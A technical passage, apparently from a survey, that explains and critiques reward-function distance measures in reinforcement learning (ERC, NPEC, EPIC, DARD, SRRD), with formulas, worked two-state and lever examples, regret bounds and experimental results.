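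### Episode return correlation

Gleave and colleagues devised two distances as baselines for their own. Episode return correlation, or ERC, takes a sample of complete runs and calculates each run's return under both reward functions. It then turns the correlation ρ between the two sets of returns into a Pearson distance:

ERC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the returns agree perfectly and 1 when they are perfectly opposed. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to every return does not change the distance.

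Shaping also makes no difference if every run starts in the same state and continues forever, but it can matter when start states are random. In the two-state example, suppose each of the three policies compared earlier runs once from A and once from B. The shaping lowers only the returns from B. The correlation between original and shaped returns is exactly 1 within each group of three runs that share a start state, but only 0.495 across all six runs. This gives an ERC distance of 0.50 between two equivalent reward functions.

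Larger potentials can give the distance almost any value. If both reward functions give one start state a huge potential of the same sign, the start state accounts for nearly all the variation in returns, so the distance approaches 0 even if the original goals were opposed. If the potentials have opposite signs, it approaches 1 even if the goals were the same.

ERC is still easy to calculate and takes little compute. Gleave and colleagues got reasonable results from it on two simulated walking robots, where all the reward functions had similar shaping, but they advise against relying on it alone.

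### Nearest point in the equivalence class

The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class or NPEC, deals with shaping directly. It considers every reward function that scaling and shaping can produce from R₁ and finds the one closest to R₂. Call the remaining distance D(R₁, R₂). Because D doubles when R₂ doubles, NPEC divides it by the distance from a reward function that is zero everywhere:

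NPEC(R₁, R₂) = D(R₁, R₂) / D(0, R₂)

The search can rescale only R₁. If it could rescale both reward functions, it could make the distance between any two goals arbitrarily small by shrinking both towards zero.

This makes the distance depend on the order of the two functions. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two states, no discounting and a single action that leaves the agent in place. One reward function gives 0 and 2 in the two states, and the other gives 1 and 1. Halving the first function's rewards gives 0 and 1, which differs from 1 and 1 by ½ on average. Rescaling 1 and 1 cannot reduce its average difference from 0 and 2 below 1. The denominator is 1 in both directions, so NPEC is ½ in one direction and 1 in the other.

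Asymmetry alone would not disqualify a distance, because regret is asymmetric too. But in this example the agent has only one action, so regret is zero in both directions, and the difference between ½ and 1 has nothing to do with behaviour.

NPEC also takes a lot of computation, because the search covers infinitely many potentials. For larger problems, Gleave and colleagues trained a neural network to find a good one. This search may miss the best potential in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio can be too high or too low. For the simulated walking robots, the ratio often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum.

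Both baselines failed in PointMass, a simple task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. For two equivalent reward functions, ERC gave a distance of 0.56 because of the random start states, and NPEC gave 0.58 because of errors in the search. The NPEC comparisons took 31 hours according to the paper's main text, but a little over 8 hours according to a table in its appendix. Even the shorter time is about twice the estimated time for training policies on the reward functions.

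Both distances depend heavily on which transitions are sampled, as results on a test set do. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage for the maze task. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. On runs by an expert policy, which rarely goes near that spot, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was below 0.00001 under ERC and about 0.006 under NPEC. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. When the sample mixed expert and random moves, the distances rose to 0.17 under ERC and 0.60 under NPEC.

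## EPIC: comparing reward functions without knowing the environment

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare two reward functions without training a policy or knowing the environment's dynamics. They believed it was the first quantitative method of this kind. EPIC requires the two reward functions, the discount factor and a set of transitions on which to compare them. It first replaces each reward function with a standard representative, which removes any potential shaping. It then measures the correlation between the two representatives, which removes differences in scale. The resulting distance lies between 0 and 1.

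### Removing the shaping

The representative is the canonically shaped reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ E[R(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over the random variables, which are written in capitals. S and S′ are independent draws from a single distribution over states, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions. The tester chooses both distributions. The draws don't depend on the environment's dynamics, so S′ can be a state that the agent could never reach from s in one step.

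The formula is easier to read if m(s) stands for the average reward for leaving state s, with the action and the next state drawn at random, and m̄ stands for the average of m over all states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

The two middle terms are potential shaping with m as the potential, and the last term is a constant, so C(R) ranks policies exactly as R does. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues describe C(R) as the version of R whose mean reward for leaving any state is zero. With a discount below 1, only one shaped version of R has this property, so C maps all reward functions that differ only by shaping to the same function.

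Suppose someone shapes R with a potential that is 10 at one state and 0 elsewhere, with a discount of 0.9. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving that state by 10. It also lowers the state's average reward m(s) by 10, apart from a constant, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. Shaping raises every reward for entering the state by 9 and lowers γm(s′) by 9, again apart from a constant, so adding γm(s′) cancels that change too. The leftover constants depend on the average potential, and subtracting γm̄ cancels them because S and S′ have the same distribution and therefore the same average potential.

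In the two-state example from earlier, moving from A to B earns 1, every other transition earns 0, and the shaped version has a potential of 10 at B. The reward doesn't depend on the action. If A and B are equally likely to be drawn, the original rewards have m(A) = 0.5, m(B) = 0 and m̄ = 0.25, so the canonical reward for moving from A to B is 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.275. The shaped rewards have m(A) = 5, m(B) = −5.5 and m̄ = −0.25, which gives the same canonical reward, 10 − 4.95 − 5 + 0.225 = 0.275. The table adds a compressed goal that gives a reward of 1 for any transition ending at B, regardless of where the agent came from.

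| Transition | Original | Shaped | Canonical form of both | Compressed goal | Its canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.275 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0.225 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 0 | −1 | −0.225 | 1 | 0.5 |

### Measuring what is left

EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards, √((1 − ρ) / 2), where ρ is their correlation over the coverage distribution. ERC applies the same formula to the returns of whole runs instead of to single transitions.

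The original and shaped rewards have identical canonical forms, so their EPIC distance is 0, although their L2 distance is 13.5. For the original and the compressed goal, with all four transitions equally likely, the average product of the canonical rewards is 0.0125 and the standard deviations are 0.251 and 0.5. The correlation is 0.0125 / (0.251 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10, so the distance is 0.67. In this case, the large distance correctly indicates a large loss. An agent that starts at A and optimises the compressed goal goes to B and stays there, for a true return of 1. Alternating would have earned it 5.26, and the worst possible return is 0, so it loses 81 per cent of the range of possible returns.

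EPIC is a pseudometric because the Pearson distance is a pseudometric. The Pearson distance between two variables is half the root-mean-square difference between them after each is shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Root-mean-square differences obey the triangle inequality, so the Pearson distance and EPIC do too.

### Choosing the coverage

The tester has to choose the distributions behind the averages and the coverage distribution behind the correlation. The averages remove shaping whatever the choice, but a narrow choice lets a few transitions dominate the canonical form. Gleave and colleagues prove that changing the reward of a single transition from x to x′ under action u by an amount λ changes the added shaping by at most

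λ × (1 + γ P(x)) × P(u) × P(x′),

where P is the probability of drawing that state or action. With 100 equally likely states, 4 equally likely actions and a discount of 0.9, an error of 1 in one reward shifts the shaping by no more than about 0.0025. With two equally likely states and one action, the limit is 0.725.

The coverage distribution has a more direct effect, since it determines which differences count. If a state is in neither the coverage distribution nor the state distribution, its rewards don't affect the distance. According to the EPIC paper's slides, a rule of thumb is that EPIC overestimates similarity when coverage is narrow and underestimates it when coverage is broad.

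In large problems, a tester estimates EPIC from two samples, one of transitions from the coverage distribution and one of random states and actions for calculating the averages. The number of reward queries is roughly the product of the two sample sizes. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 of each in their main experiments, which required more than a billion queries, but much smaller samples were also adequate. With 4,096 of each, 25 comparisons on the PointMass task took 17 seconds, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals were at most about 0.023 wide. Training policies on the same reward functions would have taken over four hours.

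### The bound on regret

Let π₁ be optimal for R₁ and π₂ optimal for R₂. With finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K ‖R₁‖ / (1 − γ) × EPIC(R₁, R₂).

The norm ‖R₁‖ is the square root of the average squared reward over the coverage distribution. As in the bound for raw reward values, K is a number such that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the transition occurs in the coverage distribution.

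The factor of 16 comes from that earlier bound, which limits regret to 2K / (1 − γ) times the average absolute difference in reward. The proof applies it to the two canonical rewards after rescaling each to a norm of 1. Their root-mean-square difference is then twice the EPIC distance, and the average absolute difference can't be larger, so regret on this scale is at most 4K / (1 − γ) times the EPIC distance. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this by the norm of R₁'s canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R₁‖ because the canonical reward combines R₁ with three averages of R₁, none of which has a larger norm than R₁ itself.

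Skalse and colleagues found a gap between this proof and how testers use EPIC. The rescaling argument requires the coverage distribution to match the distribution used to compute the averages, in which the current state, action and next state are drawn independently. In the experiments, the coverage distribution came from agents acting in the environment, so the next state depended on the current one. The bound could probably be repaired, since the mismatch only shifts the canonical reward by a constant, but the repaired bound would also depend on the size of rewards outside the coverage distribution.

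The size of K depends on the coverage distribution. If either optimal policy ever makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no value of K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound. If the transition is rare in the coverage distribution, K is large and the bound is weak. Uniform coverage always gives a finite K, at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, but it puts much of its probability on transitions that never happen. The tightest bound comes from coverage that resembles the behaviour of the two optimal policies, but a tester would have to find those policies first, which EPIC is meant to avoid. Even with suitable coverage, the bound can be loose. In the two-state example it is about 215, while the actual regret is 4.26.

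The theorem's bound depends on the dynamics only through K, so a tester can measure the distance once and apply the bound to an environment that hasn't been built yet, provided the states, actions and discount are the same and the coverage includes the transitions that matter there. Training a policy and watching its behavior gives no such guarantee outside the test environment.

A similar bound holds for continuous states and actions if the rewards change smoothly. Without smoothness, a reward function could match the true one everywhere except along the exact path of an optimal policy. A continuous coverage distribution would give that path zero probability, so the difference would not affect the distance.

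#### Using a stand-in for the true reward

Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a tester can compare candidates with a proxy when the true reward is hard to consult. If the proxy is within 0.02 of the true reward and a candidate is 0.10 from the proxy, the candidate is at most 0.12 from the true reward, so the tester can use 0.12 in the regret bound. A designer can check hundreds of compressed versions of a goal this way.

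Outside benchmarks, there is often no true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward functions learned by different methods and looking for clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods have arrived at similar answers. But methods trained on the same flawed data could also agree, and the distances would not reveal their shared mistake.

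### Experiments on grids and mazes

Gleave and colleagues first tried EPIC on hand-written reward functions for a grid of nine squares. One of these, Dense, is a rescaled and shaped version of another, Sparse, so the distance between them is 0 even though they look different. The distance between Path and Cliff, the two reward functions from the earlier cliff example, is 0.27, so EPIC detects a difference that appears in the optimal policies only when the floor is slippery.

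EPIC was less informative on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Every comparison between a running reward and a backflip reward gave a distance of about 0.71, the value for zero correlation. ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of movement, a similarity that EPIC missed.

The main experiment used four learned reward functions in PointMaze, the maze task described earlier. One was learned by regression on correct reward labels, one from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that produced the false positive in the same maze. The table gives each function's EPIC distance from the true reward under three kinds of coverage. Random coverage comes from an agent that acts at random, expert coverage from a trained agent, and mixed coverage from an agent that switches between random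 and expert behaviour with 5 per cent probability at each step. The last two columns give the true return of new policies trained on each reward function, averaged over nine runs, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward function | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
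| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned functions, the two with EPIC distances of 0.1 or less led to returns close to those from the true reward, and the two with distances above 0.4 led to very poor returns. This held in the changed maze too, although the distances were computed only from the original. Each function's distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three kinds of coverage, and the order of the four never changed.

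Smaller differences in distance did not reliably predict return. The reward function learned by regression is closer to the true reward than the one learned from comparisons, but agents trained on the one from comparisons earned a higher return in the changed maze. They also earned more there than agents trained on the true reward, and the 95 per cent intervals for those two returns don't overlap. Some reward functions are easier for an agent to learn from, and EPIC does not measure this. The four learned functions fall into two widely separated groups, so they can't show much about how distance relates to return between those groups. Gleave and colleagues did check intermediate versions of the reward functions during training, and found that distance and regret rose and fell together.

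They also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. One came from a random agent confined to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The distance for regression rose to 0.705, so the worse of the two AIRL functions, at 0.558, looked better. The true reward probably varies so little inside the square that small errors make up much of what EPIC compares. The paper's text says the order changed under only one of the four distributions, but its table shows a second, in which the two AIRL functions swap places.

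### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make distances like EPIC give misleading results. It gives too much reward near one spot behind the wall, which a random agent rarely visits and an expert visits even less often.

Under random coverage, Mirage is 0.017 from the true reward, about half as far as the best learned function. Under expert coverage the distance is 0.00005, indistinguishable from zero. A tester choosing among the five reward functions by distance would have picked Mirage under either kind of coverage. But policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned function.

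Under mixed coverage the distance rises to 0.397, because the expert steps take the agent round the wall and the random steps then lead it away from the goal and towards the spot. The interval for the random coverage was also a warning sign. It ran from about 0.003 to 0.035, a far wider relative range than for any learned function, presumably because the estimate depended on how many rare visits each sample contained.

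Mirage is consistent with the regret theorem. An optimal policy for Mirage goes to the spot and stays there, so it keeps making transitions that are very rare in the coverage distribution. This makes K huge, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing. But a tester who sees only the distance can't tell that K is huge. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, says of EPIC that a lower distance to the true reward indicates a better reward model, which is true only with adequate coverage.

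Gleave and colleagues argue that any method that treats a reward function as a black box, including training a policy, can predict behaviour only on the transitions it samples. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Their mixture worked on Mirage, but they knew where the spot was. A designer who compresses a known goal has an advantage over someone who learns an unknown one, because the designer can inspect both reward functions, search for the transitions on which they differ most, and add those to the coverage.

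Even with perfect coverage, the result still depends on the reward used as the standard. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise reward functions, and cites an EPIC analysis as evidence that later revisions mostly adjust coefficients. It also examines the reference rewards that come with robot benchmarks. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, 9 earned more than three quarters of the reference reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. A learned reward at distance 0 from such a reference would also favour hopping backwards.

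### A small distance with the largest possible loss

Skalse and colleagues accept that EPIC bounds regret, and they strengthen the result. They prove that for some constant U, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × ‖R₁‖ × EPIC(R₁, R₂).

This covers all pairs of policies, not just optimal ones, and the same U works for all dynamics and start distributions. The objection is to the term ‖R₁‖, because a reward function can have very large entries even when the gap between the best and worst achievable returns is very small.

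Suppose that at each step an agent pulls a left or a right lever, and then a fair coin decides the next state, heads or tails. The true goal gives a reward of 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right, and the compressed goal swaps these two rewards. Both goals also give 100 for heads and −100 for tails. The agent can't influence the coin, so the coin rewards average zero under every policy. The best policy for the compressed goal is to always pull the right lever, which is the worst policy for the true goal, so the normalised regret is 1.

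With uniform coverage, the canonical rewards are the original rewards minus 0.5. Both consist almost entirely of coin payments, so their correlation is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005. Payments of 10,000 instead of 100 would reduce the distance to 0.00005 without changing the regret. The original theorem still holds, and with payments of 100 and a discount of 0.9 it limits the regret to about 160. The actual regret is 10, which is also the largest regret possible here, so the bound is too loose to be informative.

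Skalse and colleagues' proof works the same way in any environment. It takes a reward function and its negative, shrinks both, and adds a large term that S′-redistribution allows. The added term makes the two look alike without affecting any choice. In a deterministic environment, it can simply reward impossible transitions. The proof covers every distance that removes only shaping and scale in the way EPIC does, so a different norm or canonical form would not make EPIC sound.

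### A large distance with no loss

EPIC is not complete either. Skalse and colleagues prove this with a pair of reward functions much like one described earlier. The first function rewards a single action, giving one amount for staying and another for moving, and the second swaps the two amounts. Both rank policies the same way under any dynamics, so optimizing one instead of the other never produces a worse policy.

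With two states, two actions, amounts of 1 and 0.5, uniform coverage and a discount of 0.9, the EPIC distance between them is 0.36. That is more than the 0.27 between Path and Cliff, which do lead to different behaviour on a slippery floor. This kind of error is less dangerous than the one in the lever example, because it leads a designer to reject a harmless compression rather than accept a harmful one, but it still wastes memory on detail that could never affect a decision.

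### One number for every environment

Gleave and colleagues built EPIC to compare reward functions that may later be used under unknown dynamics, and by that standard the small distance in the lever example is reasonable. Suppose a new machine makes the coin land heads nine times in ten when the left lever is pulled, but keeps it fair when the right lever is pulled. The left lever is now worth 81 on average under the true goal and 80 under the compressed one, while the right lever is worth 0 under the true goal and 1 under the compressed one. The two goals now rank all policies the same way, mainly because of the coin payments that previously hid their disagreement.

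The same pair of reward functions therefore has the largest possible regret with one machine and none with the other, so no distance that ignores the dynamics can reflect the regret accurately with both. Gleave and colleagues had already used the world of random moves described earlier to show that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment.

This argument justifies EPIC's overstatement of the loss in a particular environment, but not the distance of 0.36 between the two functions with swapped amounts. Those functions agree in every environment, and a distance could in principle reflect that without depending on the dynamics.

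When the environment is known, a distance that uses its dynamics can predict regret better than EPIC does. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with the regret between optimal policies was 0.778, while a distance that uses the dynamics to remove S′-redistribution as well reached 0.856. EPIC also needs reward values for transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* addresses this problem.

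## DARD and SRRD: comparing rewards on transitions that can occur

EPIC removes potential shaping by averaging rewards over random next states, whether or not the agent could reach them. In a corridor of 100 cells where a robot moves one cell left or right at each step, at least 98 of the possible next cells are out of reach. Including them is harmless if someone has specified a sensible reward for every transition. But a learned reward function can give arbitrary rewards to impossible transitions, because its training data contain none. If the rewards exist only as a record of observed transitions, the impossible ones have no rewards to average.

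Two later distances stay closer to transitions that can occur. Wulfe and colleagues introduced the dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* to avoid relying on arbitrary rewards for transitions that cannot occur. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos introduced the sparsity resilient reward distance (SRRD) to handle rewards that are missing when the data cover few transitions.

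### How DARD removes shaping

DARD needs a model of the environment's dynamics, which can itself be learned. It transforms each reward function as follows:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action. S′ comes from the dynamics after a random action in s, and S″ comes from the dynamics after a random action in s′. As in EPIC, the distance is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over a coverage distribution.

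Suppose the robot in the corridor moves from cell 3 to cell 4, and rewards depend only on the two cells. S′ can be cell 2 or 4, the cells the robot could have reached from cell 3, and S″ can be cell 3 or 5, the cells it can reach from cell 4. The first two averages use only moves the robot can make. The last one pairs every S′ with every S″, which includes an impossible jump from cell 2 to cell 5. That jump covers only three cells, whereas EPIC would include jumps along the whole corridor.

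The last average is needed to cancel the shaping. If Φ is the potential, each part of the formula contributes the following shaping terms, on average:

| Part of the formula | Shaping it contributes |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S″) | γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γΦ(S′) |
| −γR(S′, A, S″) | γΦ(S′) − γ²Φ(S″) |

The right-hand column adds up to zero as long as S′ and S″ have the same distributions wherever they appear, even if the model of the dynamics is inaccurate. A bad model therefore cannot make DARD assign a nonzero distance to two reward functions that differ only by shaping.

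DARD can still miss a real difference between reward functions if its transition model is inaccurate. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model learned from data with few collisions. If the model never predicts a collision, DARD may treat two reward functions that differ only on collisions as equivalent, unless the coverage distribution includes collisions.

### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

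Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while avoiding other moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared five reward functions with the true one. The first was a shaped version of the true reward. The second matched that version on possible transitions but returned random noise on all others. The third and fourth were fitted to the shaped reward by regression, one on real transitions and the other on transitions with shuffled next states, like those EPIC uses. The fifth was learned from preferences between stretches of behaviour.

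They also trained a policy on each reward function and measured the policy's return under the true reward. The table gives averages over five runs, with coverage from an agent that acts at random.

| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
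| Shaped, noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression, real transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the reward function learned by regression on real transitions is 0.690, close to the 0.71 for unrelated rewards. Yet agents trained on the learned function did better than agents trained on the true reward, probably because it had learned the helpful shaping. Training the regression on shuffled transitions reduces the EPIC distance to 0.014, which suggests that impossible transitions caused the high distance. The experiment's design made the problem worse, because the networks' inputs included features, such as the squared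 distance between the current and next positions, that Wulfe and colleagues chose because they are unreliable on impossible transitions.

The Reacher networks had no such features, and EPIC still failed to separate a good reward function from a bad one. It places the preference function slightly nearer the true reward than the regression function, although the policy trained on the preference function earned 32.8 and the one trained on the regression function earned 82.3. The gap between the two EPIC distances is about one and a half times its standard error, so the reversal may be chance. DARD ranks the two functions correctly under both random and expert coverage. But its distances, 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preference, are close together, even though the agent loses more than half its return with the preference function and almost none with the regression function.

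Replacing the true dynamics with a learned model made little difference in most cases. In Bouncing Balls, the distance for the regression rose from 0.028 to 0.029. The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model overestimated how far the arm's tip would move near the target, so it sampled fewer of the transitions on which the reward functions differed.

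#### Smooth rewards

DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so small errors in a learned reward can produce a large distance when the neighbours all have nearly the same reward. Suppose the true reward varies by about 1 across a room but by only 0.01 among the places a robot can reach in a step or two, and a learned reward has random errors of about 0.01. The Pearson distance over the whole room would be about 0.005. After a transformation that leaves only the local variation, the errors are as large as the signal, and the distance is about 0.38.

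Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, the maze from the EPIC experiments. With random coverage, a reward function learned by regression was 0.195 from the true reward under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. When they made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, the distances fell to 0.016 and 0.006. They recommend DARD only where at least some nearby transitions have clearly different rewards. The large DARD distance may partly reflect a real difference, since policies trained on the learned reward in the original maze had an average return of −8.0, compared with −4.7 for policies trained on the true reward.

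### Objections to DARD

Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues explain why one would be hard to get. EPIC's canonical reward is the original reward plus potential shaping and a constant, so it ranks policies as the original does. In DARD, the last average depends jointly on s and s′, and potential shaping can't produce such a term, so it is unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies as the original does. It is also unclear whether two reward functions with the same transformed reward always express the same goal. Applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once.

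Their other objection is that impossible transitions still affect the distance. In their counterexample, an agent moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, whichever of two actions it takes. Two reward functions both give 0 for every possible transition. For impossible ones, the first gives 1 for action a and 0 for action b, and the second gives 0 for a and 1 for b. Every policy has a return of 0 under both functions, so no choice can cause regret.

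In one impossible transition, the agent chooses action a in state 1 and stays there. Under the first function its reward is 1. The next two averages are 0, because the moves from 1 to 2 are possible. S′ and S″ are both state 2, so the last average is over the impossible transitions that stay in state 2, and it equals 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, the transformed reward is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. For action b it is −0.45, and under the second function the two values swap. The other impossible transitions work out the same way, and all possible transitions have a transformed reward of 0. If all 18 transitions are equally likely in the coverage distribution, the correlation is −0.993 and the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum, so DARD is not complete.

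This calculation puts impossible transitions in the coverage distribution, as Skalse and colleagues do in their definition of DARD. Wulfe and colleagues used only transitions from the simulator, where both transformed rewards in the counterexample are constant, so their correlation is undefined. But the objection doesn't depend on coverage. In the corridor, if two reward functions assign the same reward to every possible move but different rewards to the impossible jump from cell 2 to cell 5, their transformed rewards will differ even for the possible move from cell 3 to cell 4.

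DARD is not sound either. In the earlier example with two levers, a fair coin decides the next state whatever the agent does, so drawing next states from the dynamics is the same as drawing them at random. DARD then equals EPIC and fails in the same way, since its distance can be arbitrarily small even though the normalised regret is 1. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help because DARD uses them only to remove shaping, not S′-redistribution.

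In Skalse and colleagues' experiment on randomly generated environments, DARD's correlation with regret was 0.782, hardly better than EPIC's 0.778. The rewards in those environments were exact for every transition, so EPIC's calculation included no unreliable values. DARD's advantage in Bouncing Balls and Reacher therefore seems to come from avoiding such values rather than from better identifying which differences between rewards matter.

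### Transition sparsity

Transition sparsity means that a sample contains only a minority of the transitions that could be written down for its states and actions. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, before counting different actions. But an agent that can only step up, down, left or right makes fewer than 400 different transitions, however long it explores. Having too few recordings can also cause sparsity.

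Missing rewards distort the averages used to remove shaping. Suppose a tester wants the average reward for leaving a state across eight next states, but the record contains rewards for only two. The usual estimate adds those two rewards and divides by eight, so it removes only a quarter of the state's potential. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the effect by adding random shaping to a reward of 1 everywhere, in an environment with eight states and one action. EPIC's canonical reward for a given transition should be the same whatever the shaping. Over 1,000 trials, its standard deviation was 0 with every transition present, but 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

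SRRD uses the structure of the recorded transitions instead of assuming that every state leads to every other:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ the states that follow s, leaving out those where the task ends. S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts. S₄, S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₃, S₁ and S₂. The first three averages resemble DARD's, except that the third covers the whole sample, as in EPIC. On their own they would leave behind some shaping:

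γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)

Each of the four extra averages cancels one of these terms and introduces another, and the new ones cancel in pairs.

| Extra average | Cancels | Introduces |
|---|---|---|
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₁) | γ³Φ(S₅) |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γΦ(S₂) | −γ²Φ(S₆) |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₃) | γ²Φ(S₆) |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | −γ²Φ(S₄) | −γ³Φ(S₅) |

The last two averages can include impossible transitions, because S₆ does not follow S₃ and S₅ does not follow S₄. But these averages will rarely be empty. S₃ contains S₂ and S₄ contains S₁, so the averages include recorded transitions from S₂ to S₆ and from S₁ to S₅.

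### What SRRD guarantees

SRRD removes shaping exactly if every reward in its formula is available. For incomplete data, Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the relative shaping error, defined as the leftover shaping divided by an upper limit on the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, this error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The theorem assumes that transitions that follow the dynamics are almost never missing.

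The theorem is weaker evidence for SRRD than it looks. The proof bounds the worst-case leftover shaping by 2M for all three methods, then divides that bound by Z times the number of terms remaining in the formula, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. The order of the three resulting bounds therefore comes entirely from the number of terms. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that performance in practice may not follow this order.

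They also give a bound on the regret between optimal policies:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 32K ‖R₁‖ / (1 − γ) × SRRD(R₁, R₂)

K and ‖R₁‖ have the same meaning as in EPIC's bound, and the constant is twice as large. But one step of the proof assumes that S₁ to S₆ all have the same distribution, and the paper shows elsewhere that SRRD, DARD and EPIC are identical in that case. The bound therefore gives no new information about sparse data, which SRRD is designed to handle.

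SRRD is neither sound nor complete. The three distances are equal when every state can lead to every other, so SRRD fails in the lever example too. If the next state is always random, it also gives a distance of 0.36, as EPIC does, between the two equivalent reward functions that swap the amounts for staying and moving.

### Experiments with sparse data

In their first experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of it on a 20-by-20 grid, so the correct distance was 0. They sampled transitions for each with an agent that moved at random, varied the number of recorded runs from 1 to 2,000, and repeated each comparison 200 times. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10 per cent, and EPIC did hardly better than a direct Pearson distance computed without removing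 shaping. A grid version of Bouncing Balls gave similar results.

A distance that was always 0 would have done perfectly on this test, so the second experiment checked whether SRRD can also tell different reward functions apart. It used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example according to the most similar examples it already has. Each example was a reward function derived from an agent's behaviour, and the label was the agent or, in some cases, the type of agent. The experiment covered seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot demonstrations and hospital records, and used four ways of obtaining the rewards in each. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over those four ways.

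| Domain | Direct | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 73 | 74 | 77 | 80 |
| Bouncing Balls | 49 | 53 | 56 | 58 |
| Drone combat | 70 | 75 | 74 | 81 |
| StarCraft II | 73 | 74 | 75 | 77 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 68 | 70 | 69 | 72 |
| Robot manipulation | 82 | 84 | 82 | 87 |
| Hospital records | 57 | 59 | 57 | 61 |

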